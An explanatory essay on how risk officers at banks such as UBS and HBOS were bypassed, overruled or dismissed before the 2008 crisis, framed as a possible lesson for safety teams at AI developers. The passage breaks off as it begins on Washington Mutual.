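# How banks sidelined their risk officers before 2008, and what it suggests about safety teams at AI developers

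## What can a bank's risk officers do to stop a profitable desk?

Banks earn money by taking risks, such as lending to people who may not repay and holding securities whose prices may fall. A large bank has a risk function, led by a chief risk officer (CRO), whose staff measure and limit those risks and do not trade or lend themselves. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, the risk functions of several large banks failed to stop positions that later caused enormous losses. The businesses that held those positions were reporting record profits at the time. At some banks, executives overruled, bypassed or replaced the risk officers who objected, while at others the officers did not see the danger.

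Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now employ safety teams to assess or reduce the dangers of their own models. Like banks' risk officers, these teams may have to argue against work that brings in money. Whether the banks' experience applies to them depends on details such as what a risk officer could forbid and who could reverse the decision.

### The three lines

The traders and bankers who want to take risks work on desks, teams that each run one line of business and that the bank judges by profit. Supervisors call the desks the first of three "lines of defence", a scheme in the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks*, a 2015 international standard. The risk function is the second line. Better Regulation's *Principle 6* (2015), which reproduces part of the standard, makes this function responsible for overseeing risk-taking across the whole bank and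 says it should have the authority to do so. Internal audit is the third line. Auditors check whether the bank's controls work rather than judging individual trades, and they answer to the board of directors, as the Financial Stability Institute's *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023) explains.

Banks had all three groups well before 2015. Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, employed roughly 450 risk professionals by 2008 and went bankrupt that September. The industry ranked its risk staff among the best, so a shortage of risk officers does not explain much by itself. Both the staff count and the ranking come from the investigation that followed the bankruptcy, *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010).

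### What the desks wanted to keep

Mortgages reached the trading desks through two rounds of packaging. Banks bought home loans, many of them "subprime" (made to borrowers with weak credit), pooled them, and sold securities that paid out as the borrowers repaid. They then pooled those securities into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and sold claims on the pool, called tranches, which were ranked by seniority. Losses reached a tranche only after wiping out all the tranches below it. The super senior tranche was at the top, above tranches rated AAA, the highest grade that rating agencies give.

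The idea came from J.P. Morgan. Donald MacKenzie's *Fool's Gold*, in the London Review of Books, describes an early deal on $9.7 billion of loans in which the bank sold tranches worth only $700 million. The bank thought losses beyond that sum too unlikely to be worth paying investors to bear, so at first it kept the remaining $9 billion of risk. Mortgage desks later kept the top tranche for a more mundane reason. It paid very little interest because everyone considered it almost free of risk, so few outside investors wanted it. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), an inquiry into UBS's losses, notes that such a position was attractive only in bulk, because each dollar of it earned so little.

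Suppose a desk asks to keep $2 billion of super senior tranches, which pay 0.2 percentage points more than the bank's own cost of borrowing. The position earns $4 million a year. If its price fell by 1%, the bank would lose $20 million, or five years of that income, and if it fell by 20%, the bank would lose $400 million, or 100 years of it. In August 2008 The Economist published the confessions of an anonymous risk manager at a large global bank. He wrote that his department had not believed AAA assets could lose more than about 1% of their value, but some later lost 20%.

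### How the risk function measures the trade

The proposal first needs a measure of risk. For traded securities, this was usually value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio has a stated probability of not exceeding over a set period. *Risk Management Failures* (Stulz, 2008) gives the example of a firm with a one-day VaR of $150 million at the 95% level. If the estimate is right, the firm has a 5% chance of losing more than $150 million the next day.

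One simple way to calculate a 95% value-at-risk (VaR) figure is to take the last 100 trading days, work out what today's holdings would have gained or lost on each, and rank the results. If the five worst days all show losses above $150 million and the sixth-worst shows a loss of exactly $150 million, the VaR is $150 million. It would be the same whether the five worst losses were $160 million each or $10 billion each.

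VaR therefore leaves out tail risk, the chance of a rare, very large loss that does not show up in ordinary years. The hedge fund manager David Einhorn, in The New York Times' *Risk Mismanagement* (2009), compared VaR to an air bag that works "all the time, except when you have a car accident." In Stulz's example, a firm with a one-day VaR of $100 million at 99% could exceed it once in 100 days, lose $10 billion on that day, and still pass every statistical test that counts how often losses exceed VaR. Two other weaknesses mattered in 2007. A one-day measure assumes that the bank can sell or hedge within a day, which stops being true when buyers disappear. The calculation also relies on past data, which contained no fall in house prices at a time when banks held large amounts of subprime securities. UBS reported that its losses exceeded its VaR on no days in 2006 and on 29 days in 2007.

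All this helps the desk with its $2 billion of super senior tranches. AAA mortgage securities had hardly moved in price before they collapsed, so the position would have added almost nothing to the bank's VaR.

Stress tests are meant to fill the gap. They estimate how much the bank would lose in a plausible but unlikely worst case, without estimating how probable that case is. Risk officers can replay an old shock, such as the stock market crash of 1987, or invent a new one. Inventing one takes judgment, which is easier to dispute than a statistic. Stulz asks why a bank would listen to a risk manager's fears about house prices when its own property experts think a sharp fall unlikely. A stress test also doesn't stop a desk from taking risks unless the bank sets a limit on the loss the test may show. Lehman, for example, set no such limit.

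### Which limit applies, and who can lift it

A risk limit is a ceiling on how much risk a desk, a division or the whole bank may take. The broadest limit comes from the bank's risk appetite, the total loss it says it is prepared to bear over a stated period. Valukas describes how Lehman calculated this as a dollar figure for one year. In an example with invented numbers, a bank budgets for $20 billion of revenue. It expects to lose $4 billion of that in a bad year because customers do less business, and it needs $13 billion to keep its staff and give shareholders a tolerable return. The limit is the remaining $3 billion, which the bank can afford to lose on risky positions.

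Each of those inputs is a judgment, and the first is a forecast of how well the bank itself will do. If the bank budgets for $22 billion and changes nothing else, the limit rises to $5 billion, even though nobody has argued that the bank should take more risk. Lehman's risk officers didn't control the calculation either. The finance department did it, with some input from them.

A limit on single transactions catches a very large deal that might fit inside the bank's total limit and still do serious damage. The bank can set it as a potential loss, which again depends on a model, or as a face amount, which does not. A face-amount limit is crude, but it may be the only one of these controls that would have caught the $2 billion of super senior tranches, since a security that the model rates as riskless uses up hardly any of a limit based on modeled losses. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission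 made much the same point about UBS, where most of the business lines concerned had no limit on face amounts.

If a position takes a desk over a limit, who may approve it depends on which limit it is. Banks divide the firm-wide limit among divisions, and each division's share among its desks. Under Lehman's written policy, when a desk went over its share, the division head could move spare capacity from another desk after taking the risk function's advice, or the CRO could grant a temporary waiver. If the whole division was about to go over, its head and the head of risk decided together whether to tolerate the excess for a time, revise the limit or cut the position. The Executive Committee, made up of the bank's top managers, had to approve any breach of the firm-wide limit and any deal above the single transaction limit. The risk function therefore had the most control over the smallest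 limits, while decisions about the largest risks went to managers who were also responsible for the bank's profits.

### The meeting

Much of the contest took place before any limit applied, in the meeting where the desk asked for approval. The anonymous risk manager's department had the power to say no, but it received the papers only an hour before meeting bankers who had worked on the proposal for weeks. The presentation gave the risks little space and always described them as "mitigated". The manager's staff often disliked what they saw but could not produce a hard argument on the spot. If they refused anyway, a senior trader would telephone the manager, as their boss, to complain. With earnings under pressure and markets calm, the department gave the desk the benefit of the doubt and reluctantly approved marginal deals.

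Bookstaber (2007), in *This Is the End*, imagined a similar exchange over a $40 billion position. The risk manager warns that a 10% fall in price would erase several years of the desk's profits. The traders answer that anyone can dream up a scenario, that they make money by taking risks, and that he is welcome to suggest a better way. Bookstaber argues that the traders win because they know their own market better than a risk manager ever can, which gives them the advantage in any argument about detail.

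People who say that a bank "had risk management" tend to conflate three different powers. An officer who advises can be right and change nothing, because the desk may ignore him. An officer who sets a limit decides in advance how much risk the desk can take before it has to ask permission. An officer with a veto can block a particular trade, unless someone more senior overrules him, but he needs the nerve to do so every time. Banks differed in how much power they gave their risk officers. The Institute of International Finance, an association of banks, lists a veto for the chief risk officer as one example of practice.

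Stulz argues that the board and top management, not risk officers, should decide which risks a bank takes. Risk officers, in his view, should measure risks, explain them to those decision-makers and make sure that the bank takes only the risks it has chosen. He has a point, because a bank whose risk officers could block anything would make few loans. But his argument assumes that risk officers' warnings reach the board and top management intact and in time.

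### How a bank sidelines its risk officers

Sidelining means that people whose job is to question risk lose their authority, information, staff, budget or post. Some of these losses are much less visible than a dismissal.

- Executives hear an objection and approve the trade anyway.
- The bank raises a limit after a desk has broken it, so that the breach disappears and the position stays. Managers at Lehman lobbied for this, and got it, when they ran over their limits on total assets.
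- The bank exempts a business. Lehman's single transaction limits covered loans to heavily indebted companies but left out commercial real estate.
- Information arrives late or in part. At UBS, one approval process for CDO hedges began only once the bank already held the CDOs, which left the officers little to decide.
- A senior risk post stays empty. Lehman had no global head of market risk throughout 2007 and 2008.
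- The bank cuts the risk function's budget, or lets the desks grow while the budget stands still, so that the same staff have to check far more trades.
- The bank dismisses the officer, or moves him or her to a job with no say over risk.

A single instance of any of these doesn't prove bad intent. A growing bank may have good reason to raise a limit, and a post can stay vacant because the right candidate is hard to find. The evidence is stronger if the change came soon after an officer's objection and favored the business the officer had questioned.

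### Officers who lost the argument and officers who never made it

A large loss does not show that anyone sidelined the risk officers, or even that they made a mistake. Stulz imagines a fund with a 99% chance of gaining 25% in a year and a 1% chance of losing 70%. The expected return is 24.05%, and managers who understand those odds may sensibly accept them. If the chance of the big loss is really 25%, the expected return drops to 1.25% and the investment is a poor one. After a single 70% loss, an outsider cannot tell which fund it was, so he has to find out what the managers knew when they decided to invest.

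To learn whether a bank's risk officers lacked power or missed the danger, we have to look for objections they made before the losses. Where officers warned and executives went ahead anyway, the remedies are those that give officers more power. Officers would answer to the board, which would also set their pay and tenure, only the board could remove the chief risk officer, and division heads could not loosen risk limits. Where officers saw nothing wrong, these remedies would have achieved little, because officers would have used the added power to act on the same mistaken belief. The anonymous risk manager's department already reported to the board and had the right to refuse trades. It used that right to make desks sell the lower CDO tranches but let them keep the top ones. In January 2007, he had gathered his team to name the five biggest risks of the coming year, and when someone asked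 where a liquidity crisis would come from, nobody had a good answer.

Risk officers in that position need a better view of the bank's exposures. *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) is a review of eleven large firms by the Senior Supervisors Group, made up of regulators from five countries. It found that the firms that avoided the worst problems shared information more widely, looked at the same exposure through several measures, and revised their assumptions quickly when conditions changed. The review stopped at the end of 2007, before the worst of the crisis, so its list of successful firms was provisional.

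Failure to spot risks and pressure from the desks can occur together. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that UBS's risk controllers had recognized the danger and ignored it. It also found that the desks pressed them daily for quick, favorable decisions, and that the controllers tended to do their checks as quickly and sparingly as they could. Officers who work that way will miss things, so giving them better models without relieving the pressure solves only part of the problem.

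## Were UBS's risk controllers overruled, or did they miss the danger?

UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, wrote down about $42.8 billion on American mortgages and related debts in 2007 and the first half of 2008, far more than most of its competitors. Most of the evidence suggests that its risk controllers did not see the danger. They could refuse transactions, yet the public record contains no objection from them to the position that lost the most. But they also worked under pressure that discouraged them from looking for it, and in March 2007 a risk committee turned down a limit that might have reduced the losses.

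### Two accounts, one of them by the bank

The evidence comes mainly from two documents, one by UBS and one by its supervisor, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission. In January 2008 the Commission opened an investigation, sent the bank a detailed questionnaire and required it to investigate itself. UBS delivered its answers on 4 April and released a summary, the Shareholder Report, dated 18 April. The Commission also made its own inquiries and interviewed people at the bank, and on 30 September it published a short summary of a longer, confidential report. The Commission confirmed UBS's conclusions on every relevant point, but its agreement is weaker evidence because it relied partly on the bank's own inquiry.

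UBS had reasons to be both frank and cautious. Swissinfo reported that the bank gave shareholders the document two days before they were to vote on raising SFr15 billion of new capital. The chairman, Marcel Ospel, had resigned at the beginning of that month, and the remaining executives could safely criticize a system that departed colleagues had run. Lawsuits were a reason for caution. UBS later decided not to sue its former executives, and Swissinfo's *Ex-UBS chiefs dodge legal action* quotes the worry that a case could weaken the bank's position in future lawsuits. A bank with that worry is better off describing mistakes than saying that people knew the risks. The Commission was in an awkward position too, because it had supervised UBS while the bank built up its risky investments. It acknowledged that supervisors had also failed to recognize the risks in time.

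Neither document was meant to blame individuals, and UBS did not rank the causes it listed. Shareholders wanted more. Questions about the 2007 results and the board's accountability dominated a very lengthy discussion at the April meeting, according to UBS's *AGM minutes*. The lack of attention to individuals matters here because particular people sideline others, and an inquiry into systems and processes can easily miss that.

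### A $50 billion carry trade

UBS's CDO desk was part of the investment bank's fixed-income business, which traded bonds and other debt. The desk packaged mortgage securities into CDOs and kept the super senior tranches, which were ranked to lose money last. Outside investors had little interest in these tranches because they paid so little. By the time the crisis began, the desk held about $50 billion of them. UBS had also bought tranches from third parties, and these made up $20.8 billion of the total, according to a passage of the Shareholder Report quoted in Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*.

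Cheap money made this worthwhile. UBS had an AA+ credit rating and could borrow at low rates. Until the summer of 2007 it passed that money on to all its businesses on the same terms, whatever they bought and however hard the assets might be to sell. The CDO desk borrowed at the internal rate, held tranches that paid slightly more and kept the difference, a strategy called a carry trade. If the difference were 0.2 percentage points, an invented figure, $50 billion of tranches would earn $100 million a year. UBS wrote down its super senior tranches by about $21.7 billion, which is 217 years of income at that rate.

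Euromoney's *Editors letter* explains that UBS paid traders bonuses on the profit it recorded on the first day of these trades, before the income came in. UBS wrote that it had essentially based bonuses on revenue after staff costs, "with no formal account taken of the quality or sustainability of those earnings." A trader who borrowed cheaply from the parent company to buy something that yielded more could therefore earn as much as one who had found a good investment.

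The bonus finding explains why the desk wanted to grow, but it reveals little about the controllers, whose pay the Commission did not discuss in its public summary. FinanceAsia reported that the shareholder group Ethos asked how UBS had measured its chief risk officer's performance. The answer would help show whether he too gained when the desks grew.

Nearly all the remaining write-downs, about $21.1 billion, came from carry trades in AAA-rated securities by two other units. These were the desk that invested the group's spare cash and Dillon Read Capital Management, an in-house hedge fund that UBS launched in June 2006 and had closed by the autumn of 2007.

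### How the position dropped out of the risk reports

UBS's controllers relied mainly on VaR and stress tests, and the CDO desk's position barely showed up in either. The first reason was that UBS's models treated an AAA-rated super senior tranche much like AAA-rated corporate or government debt. They did not account for how quickly losses can wipe out the lower tranches, which protect the top one, when many mortgages go bad together. The models calculated that the position added nothing to VaR, so it did not appear in key internal risk reports. It also required little regulatory capital, the shareholders' money that supervisors make a bank hold against losses.

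UBS's hedges appeared to remove the remaining risk. The bank insured some tranches individually with specialist bond insurers, and relied mainly on its own internal ratings to judge whether those insurers could pay. It did not account for the obvious problem that an insurer is more likely to fail when the CDOs it has insured lose value.

For the largest group of tranches, the desk bought much less protection. It typically covered only 2% to 4% of the position, because statistical analysis of past prices indicated that this would be enough, according to Salmon's extracts from the Shareholder Report. The Commission describes this as protection against the first losses. If a $1 billion tranche with 3% protection fell in value by 20%, the hedge would pay $30 million and UBS would lose the other $170 million. The desk still considered such a position fully hedged. UBS's reports to senior management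 left out hedged positions, so this tranche would have appeared in them as zero. By the end of 2007, trades of this kind had produced about 63% of the losses on super senior tranches.

An article in CFO magazine calls this netting to zero the worst of UBS's errors, because it kept the positions out of the VaR figures and many risk reports. Senior managers had no concise overview of the bank's subprime mortgage holdings before hedges. In August 2007 UBS had CHF 173.8 billion of positions that would lose money if the American mortgage market fell and CHF 66.1 billion that would gain.

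Stress tests were the top executives' main tool for managing risk, and they should have caught what VaR missed. But the bank had discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic. The stress tests, VaR and the desk's choice of a 2% to 4% hedge all relied on historical statistics from a period when AAA mortgage securities had not yet fallen much, so they seemed to confirm each other without providing independent evidence. UBS later stopped including its American mortgage exposures in its daily VaR. According to *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*, a Risk.net news story, the bank had concluded that VaR could not measure or control the risk of such illiquid positions.

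All of this supports the view that the controllers missed the danger. The bank's normal methods hid the position from them and misled executives and traders as well, so the desk had no need to hide it. This explanation is weakest on the hedge, because someone in the risk function could have asked, without special foresight about house prices, why 3% protection made a position safe.

### Questions the controllers did not ask

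Lanka Business Online's *UBS explains huge subprime losses* reports the bank's admission that its market risk control team did not sufficiently "challenge" the CDO desk, even as its subprime holdings grew significantly. According to CFO, neither the desk nor its risk controllers tried to analyze the quality of the underlying assets. They would have had trouble doing so because UBS's risk systems lacked needed information about the mortgages, including the years in which lenders had made them. A controller who distrusted the credit ratings would have had to collect the data before he could challenge them.

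The controllers also shared the traders' assumption that the securities UBS bought with its spare cash could be sold within a month at an acceptable price. The assumption proved wrong, and UBS wrote down $1.99 billion on these securities, which it had regarded as liquidity reserves to sell if it ran short of cash. The Commission found it inexplicable that UBS had not considered how fast a market can dry up.

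Salmon remarks that one would expect someone at the bank to look at a $50 billion exposure resting on price statistics and stop it. UBS's approval process helps explain why nobody did. Controllers reviewed the deals one at a time, so nobody ever had to approve the full $50 billion. The reviews also came late, and for the trades with 2% to 4% protection they began only after the bank held the tranches. UBS had a separate review for new business initiatives, which would have required someone to consider the whole activity and might have led to a ceiling on its face value. The bank was preparing such a review when the market collapsed in mid-2007.

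UBS's internal auditors had repeatedly warned about how the investment bank handled both procedures, and about its outdated computer systems. The bank knew the systems could not keep up with trading volume or new products, but was slow to fix them. This is evidence that UBS neglected its controls while the business grew. It is weaker evidence that UBS sidelined its risk controllers, since the auditors were complaining about procedures and had not identified the CDO position as a danger. The poor systems made the controllers less effective, but the Commission did not think they caused the write-downs.

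The desks' daily pressure for quick, favorable decisions is harder to classify. The Commission thought it might have been one reason why the controllers assessed risks poorly, and wrote that the pressure still existed in September 2008. Some encouragement to hurry seems to have come from outside the desks as well. Ritholtz (2008), in *Report on UBS' $37 Billion Writedown*, highlighted a passage in the Shareholder Report saying that external consultants had recommended "streamlining of risk processes." A controller who has to work fast will overlook things, which fits the view that the controllers missed the danger. He may also learn that refusals bring complaints and stop looking for reasons to refuse, in which case the desks have weakened him without overruling him. To tell which happened, an investigator would need to know how controllers who took their time were treated.

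Managers above the risk function did little better. The Irish Times' *UBS blames lax controls for losses* quotes UBS as saying there appeared to have been a "lack of challenge" to the fixed-income business's plans. These managers seem to have assumed that risk control would catch any serious problem. UBS gave its businesses cheap funding on equal terms partly because it believed its risk controls were sensitive enough to make a stricter system unnecessary. It set no limits on its total assets because it meant to control risk by other means. The traders who built up the positions were also reassured by the risk function. People who have deliberately disabled a control do not usually rely on it like this, though a bank can trust its controllers and still rush them.

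### The requests that UBS turned down

The best evidence against deliberate sidelining is that UBS sometimes refused what its profitable desks wanted. From 2004 until the crisis, its board and top executives kept a conservative risk appetite. UBS repeatedly rejected its investment bank's requests for higher risk limits and turned down various deals in leveraged finance (lending to companies that already have heavy debts).

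UBS refused risks that it could recognize. It had lost heavily on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s and came away with a strict preference for securities it could sell rather than loans it might have to keep. Super senior tranches seemed to fit that preference. At the same time, the board wanted the investment bank to overtake its rivals and had set it very ambitious profit targets. A business that has to grow but cannot get higher limits will look for assets that use very little of its existing limits. The refusals may therefore have helped push UBS towards the CDO position, although this is an inference. The people the Commission interviewed disagreed on whether the targets conflicted with the risk appetite.

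In a paper from the end of May 2007, the fixed-income managers forecast considerable growth in securitization, the business of packaging loans into securities, and calculated that it would need much higher VaR limits. They planned to request those limits, but the market collapsed before they presented the paper to the investment bank's management committee. We therefore do not know whether the controllers would have resisted the request, or whether anyone would have listened to them.

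The Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks just to earn bigger bonuses. It gave weight to the CDO desk's continued buying of super senior tranches in the second quarter of 2007, which suggested that the traders felt safe. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because traders whose bonuses depend on the first day's profit and never have to be returned might buy more even if they had doubts. The Commission's argument applies better to the controllers if their pay did not depend on the same profits, but the public documents do not show whether it did.

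UBS's chief risk officer, Walter Stuerzinger, also does not appear to have been removed for objecting. After the first losses in 2007, the bank moved him to another senior post, chief operating officer of its corporate center, according to *UBS expects subprime losses of $680 million in third quarter*, another Risk.net story.

Despite the absence of bad intent, the Commission called UBS's failure to assess and limit these positions a grave omission and ruled that it violated the Swiss banking law requirement of proper business conduct. It took no action against the current members of the bank's governing bodies because it did not consider any of them professionally or personally inadequate. It also wrote that nobody could have foreseen the practical effects of the crisis or how fast it would unfold. Yet it noted in the same document that some competitors had begun to reduce their exposure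 to American housing in the third quarter of 2006. *Finanz- und Bankenkrise* (2009), a Swiss journalist's lecture slides, names Deutsche Bank, Credit Suisse and Goldman Sachs as sellers of these securities in the spring of 2007, while UBS was buying.

### Warnings from other parts of the bank

Some journalists gave a harsher account in 2008, saying that people throughout UBS had ignored repeated warnings. There were warnings, but a warning would show that UBS sidelined its risk staff only if it came from people whose job was to check risk and concerned the kind of position that lost the money.

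The most public warnings came from analysts in the investment bank's fixed-income research group, but they did not cover AAA securities, which the analysts did not expect to suffer. The analysts wrote for clients and worked separately from the trading desks. They published plenty of evidence that the subprime market was getting worse, and gave investors a telephone presentation entitled "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" From the beginning of 2007 they also asked whether models could value subprime securities at all, or whether the bank should use the ABX instead, a family of market indexes that tracked those securities. A curious controller could have learned a lot from this research.

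People at UBS also complained about Dillon Read, raising problems with the fund's performance within six months of its launch, according to the Risk.net story *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, which cites the Shareholder Report. Closing the fund and absorbing its positions then took up a great deal of senior managers' time in 2007, when they could still have reduced the bank's other subprime holdings.

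One warning comes close to meeting both conditions. After Dillon Read's losses, the internal auditors presented an analysis to the bank's Group Risk Subcommittee. They mentioned that an AAA-rated CDO tranche can deteriorate suddenly once losses have wiped out the tranches below it. Neither UBS nor the Commission found any sign that anyone followed up on this point. The committee did ask for a detailed study of whether the investment bank was running similar risks, but the results arrived only after the crisis had started.

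The analysts knew that the mortgages were deteriorating, and the auditors had explained how bad mortgages could affect the top tranche. Anyone who had combined the two findings would have had a good argument against the CDO desk's $50 billion. The public record does not show that anyone did, or that anyone suppressed the auditors' point. A committee that wanted to protect the desk is unlikely to have ordered a study of its risks. But the committee moved too slowly while the desk was still adding to its holdings.

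### The balance sheet limit

The same committee made the decision that most resembles an overruling. UBS's senior managers had worried since 2005 about how quickly the bank's balance sheet was growing, and had discussed a hard limit on it. The top executives wanted to try other ways of shrinking it first. The investment bank, whose growth the limit would have restricted, wanted to give priority to the work of a new committee on assets and liabilities, set up in January 2007. In March 2007 the Group Risk Subcommittee rejected, for the time being, a request to introduce hard limits, and told the group treasurer to keep working on a system that would charge each business for funding according to what it bought. UBS introduced hard limits in the middle of that year and the new charges in the second and third quarters.

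The Commission considered the delay a legitimate business judgment. It did not name the people who had asked for the limit, and nothing in its account suggests that they were thinking about subprime mortgages. So managers were putting off a general control during a period of strong profits, with the support of the business it would have restrained, rather than overruling risk officers who had spotted the danger.

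The delay may still have been expensive. Like a limit on face amounts, a limit on total assets does not depend on a model, so the super senior tranches would have counted toward it despite their rating and hedge. They also earned less per dollar than almost anything else the investment bank could hold, so they would have been an obvious thing to cut. A limit in March would probably have come too late for much of the $50 billion, but the desk kept buying in the following quarter, and the limit could have stopped those purchases even if the controllers did not understand the tranches.

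## Which risk officers lost their posts or their say after objecting?

People at five firms raised objections, and most of them then lost their jobs, their staff or their access to senior managers. The clearest case is Washington Mutual, an American savings bank, where the chief executive fired a chief risk officer who was reporting fast-growing losses on the bank's loans. HBOS, a British bank, dismissed Paul Moore, the best known of these critics, but he had warned mainly about sales practices in one part of the bank, and the worst losses came from other parts. At UBS, no public record shows anyone in the risk function objecting to the position that lost the most money.

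Some of these people stayed at their firms but lost their say. Richard Bowen, for example, kept a job at the American bank Citigroup but says he lost nearly all his staff. One person retired. All five firms failed or survived only with help from a government or a buyer, so we cannot use their histories to estimate how often banks treat risk officers this way.

### Paul Moore's warnings at HBOS

The mortgage lender Halifax merged with Bank of Scotland in 2001 to form HBOS. The bank's profits grew at double-digit rates in all but one of the years to 2006, and it failed in October 2008. Moore headed group regulatory risk, the team that checked whether executives followed the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's bank supervisor. He reported to the finance director, Mike Ellis. Moore was a barrister and had been a partner at KPMG, which audited HBOS.

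Most of the detail about Moore's warnings comes from a memo he gave to a parliamentary committee in February 2009. The risk consultant van Deventer (2009) reprinted it in *A Case Study in Risk Management Failure*. In 2004 Moore's team examined the sales culture at Halifax, by then the bank's retail division, and concluded that it had got out of control. Moore told the board to think carefully about how much sales growth the division could achieve without putting customers and staff at risk. The company secretary left this out of the minutes. When Moore complained, Ellis replied that minutes were not a verbatim record and that he thought these were fine.

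A second dispute concerned a critical report on the retail division's controls. The full version was missing from the papers for the board's audit committee, so Moore circulated it himself. Ellis wrote back that it looked as if "we're making an issue of it when we're not." According to Moore, the committee's chairman thanked him and said he now understood how serious the problems were.

Moore also suggested that someone in his position should report directly to the non-executive directors, who sit on the board but do not manage the bank. He says Ellis reprimanded him for it. Years later, he made the same argument to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards. City A.M.'s *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned* reports that he told its members that executives responsible for growth might not act on concerns that get in the way of it.

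The emails in the memo are good evidence that Moore raised these matters at the time and that his boss found them unwelcome. His claim that executives threatened his team is harder to check, because he selected the extracts and had already sued the bank.

### HBOS's reasons for dismissing him

HBOS's chief executive, James Crosby, removed Moore in November 2004. In a statement carried by MPA's *Crosby quits the FSA*, Crosby said he had asked Moore to leave during a wider restructuring, in which the risk function was to report directly to the chief executive. Moore told The Herald that his job could not have become redundant, because the regulator required every bank to have someone doing it. This only partly answers Crosby, because HBOS could give the duties to somebody else. It did so by creating a more senior post, group risk director, and asking the FSA to approve Jo Dawson, a manager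 with a sales background, for the compliance role that went with it.

The FSA's own files contain stronger evidence against the redundancy account, published in *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), the official history by the FSA's two successors, the FCA and PRA. On 25 October 2004 Ellis told the supervisors in confidence that HBOS planned to appoint Dawson and that Moore would be one of her two direct reports. On 8 November the bank told Moore that he was leaving. The restructuring had still included a job for him two weeks earlier, so he seems to have lost it for some other reason.

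In December 2004, Moore alleged to the FSA that HBOS had dismissed him for doing his job well and that Dawson was unfit for hers. The audit committee hired KPMG to investigate, and the firm spent about 80 hours interviewing 28 people. In April 2005 it concluded that the quality of Moore's relationships with important colleagues was a key factor in his departure, and that it had seen no evidence that HBOS removed him for performing too well. KPMG told the FSA that the case against him was largely incontestable because the non-executive directors had criticized him so openly.

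This finding is hard to separate from Moore's own version of events, because an officer whose job is to criticize executives will get on badly with some of them whether he is tactful or abrasive. It would help to know how Moore got on with people he was not criticizing. He told the FSA that he had good relations with every division except retail. His memo also quotes praise from the audit committee's chairman, a non-executive, dated 30 November 2004, after the bank had announced his departure. KPMG interviewed people after Moore had accused the bank of wrongdoing, which may have hardened their opinions.

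KPMG's independence was also questionable. The FCA and PRA called its appointment inappropriate even by the standards of the time. KPMG audited HBOS, Moore was a former KPMG partner, and one of the two partners on the inquiry had worked in the same team as him. The FSA had wanted HBOS to get Moore's formal consent, but did not insist when HBOS failed to get it. Moore says that KPMG never interviewed key witnesses, and his lawyers called its report "imbalanced", according to the BBC blog post *Making sense of the Crosby case* (2009).

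Some facts count in KPMG's favor. Moore told the FCA and PRA that he had not initially objected to the firm or its partners, and the regulators thought the review looked comprehensive. Crosby wrote to KPMG to complain that its team had interviewed "far too many people for far too long" and had been needlessly hostile. He would have had little reason to do so if he had controlled the inquiry.

Crosby was on the FSA's board when Moore's memo became public in February 2009, and he resigned within days. The Financial Services Authority (2009) defended its handling of the complaint as proper and professional. It said in the same statement that KPMG had examined whether Dawson was fit for her post, but not the bank's risk controls more generally. Crosby's claim that the investigation found "no merit" in Moore's allegations therefore goes beyond what KPMG examined. The FSA was defending its own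 conduct, but the later official history found no evidence that Crosby had improperly influenced its supervision of HBOS.

HBOS settled Moore's claim for unfair dismissal in mid-2005, paying what he calls substantial damages and requiring him to stay silent. Companies settle such claims for many reasons, so the payment does not establish why HBOS dismissed him. The redundancy explanation is weak, but it remains uncertain whether he lost his job because of what he said or how he said it.

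### What Moore had not warned about

Moore's warnings had less to do with the bank's largest losses than the press coverage of 2009 suggested. Moore's evidence from 2004 concerned the retail division, while the largest losses were in the three divisions that handled corporate lending, international lending and the bank's own investments. UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management and the Board"* (2013) gives the Parliamentary Commission's estimate that losses in those three divisions would together have made HBOS insolvent even without its funding problems.

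Moore also described his warnings more broadly over time. When he met the FSA in December 2004, he said the resistance to challenge was in retail. In the 2009 memo, he wrote that he had known HBOS "was going too fast" and was a serious risk to financial stability, and that he had told the bank so. A warning about the pace of growth did apply to corporate lending, where growth was part of the problem. But Moore's job was compliance, and the review he brought to the board was about selling to customers. Directors could not have learned which corporate loans were bad from anything he is reported to have presented in 2004.

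Angela Smith, who ran financial and operational risk, came closer. In March 2005 she told the FSA that senior managers put little weight on better risk management within the business lines, and that the board had deliberately kept resources short. She also said the heads of corporate and business banking were difficult to challenge. She left HBOS later that year, and the FSA heard that she had not settled under Dawson. Her testimony has weak points too. She had been a candidate for Dawson's job, which the supervisors thought might explain her tone. At the same meeting, she also said that controls were adequate everywhere except in the international businesses.

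Losing these people probably mattered more than ignoring any one of their warnings. Ellis had also retired, so by the end of 2005 the bank had lost its three most senior and qualified risk staff. Crosby told the FSA that Dawson needed to succeed in the post so that she could use it as "a launch pad for a more senior role". She moved on after about a year, and two more directors without a background in risk followed her, making three in three years.

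Under these directors, the risk function could do little about corporate lending. Dawson told the Parliamentary Commission that her role "was not an authority, it was an influence", with no veto. The risk staff inside each division earned more when the division did well. When the corporate division reached its limit on lending to an industry, committees typically raised the limit. The central risk team looked only at samples of loans that the business had already approved, and checked whether it had followed the approval process. Peter Hickman, the third of the directors, thought his function challenged the retail division much more effectively than the corporate one.

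In late 2008 some of the risk staff at HBOS wanted the bank to set aside more money against bad corporate loans, an issue directly tied to its losses. They had difficulty persuading senior managers, including the group risk director, and by then the bank had already made the loans. Keeping Moore would not have prevented those loans unless somebody had also examined corporate lending closely, but an officer who could object without fearing for his job might have made that scrutiny more likely.

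### Washington Mutual's two chief risk officers

Risk officers at Washington Mutual (WaMu) warned about the business that later ruined the bank. James Vanasek, chief credit officer from 1999, became the bank's first chief risk officer in 2004, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the 2011 report of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Ronald Cathcart succeeded him in December 2005. Regulators seized WaMu in September 2008.

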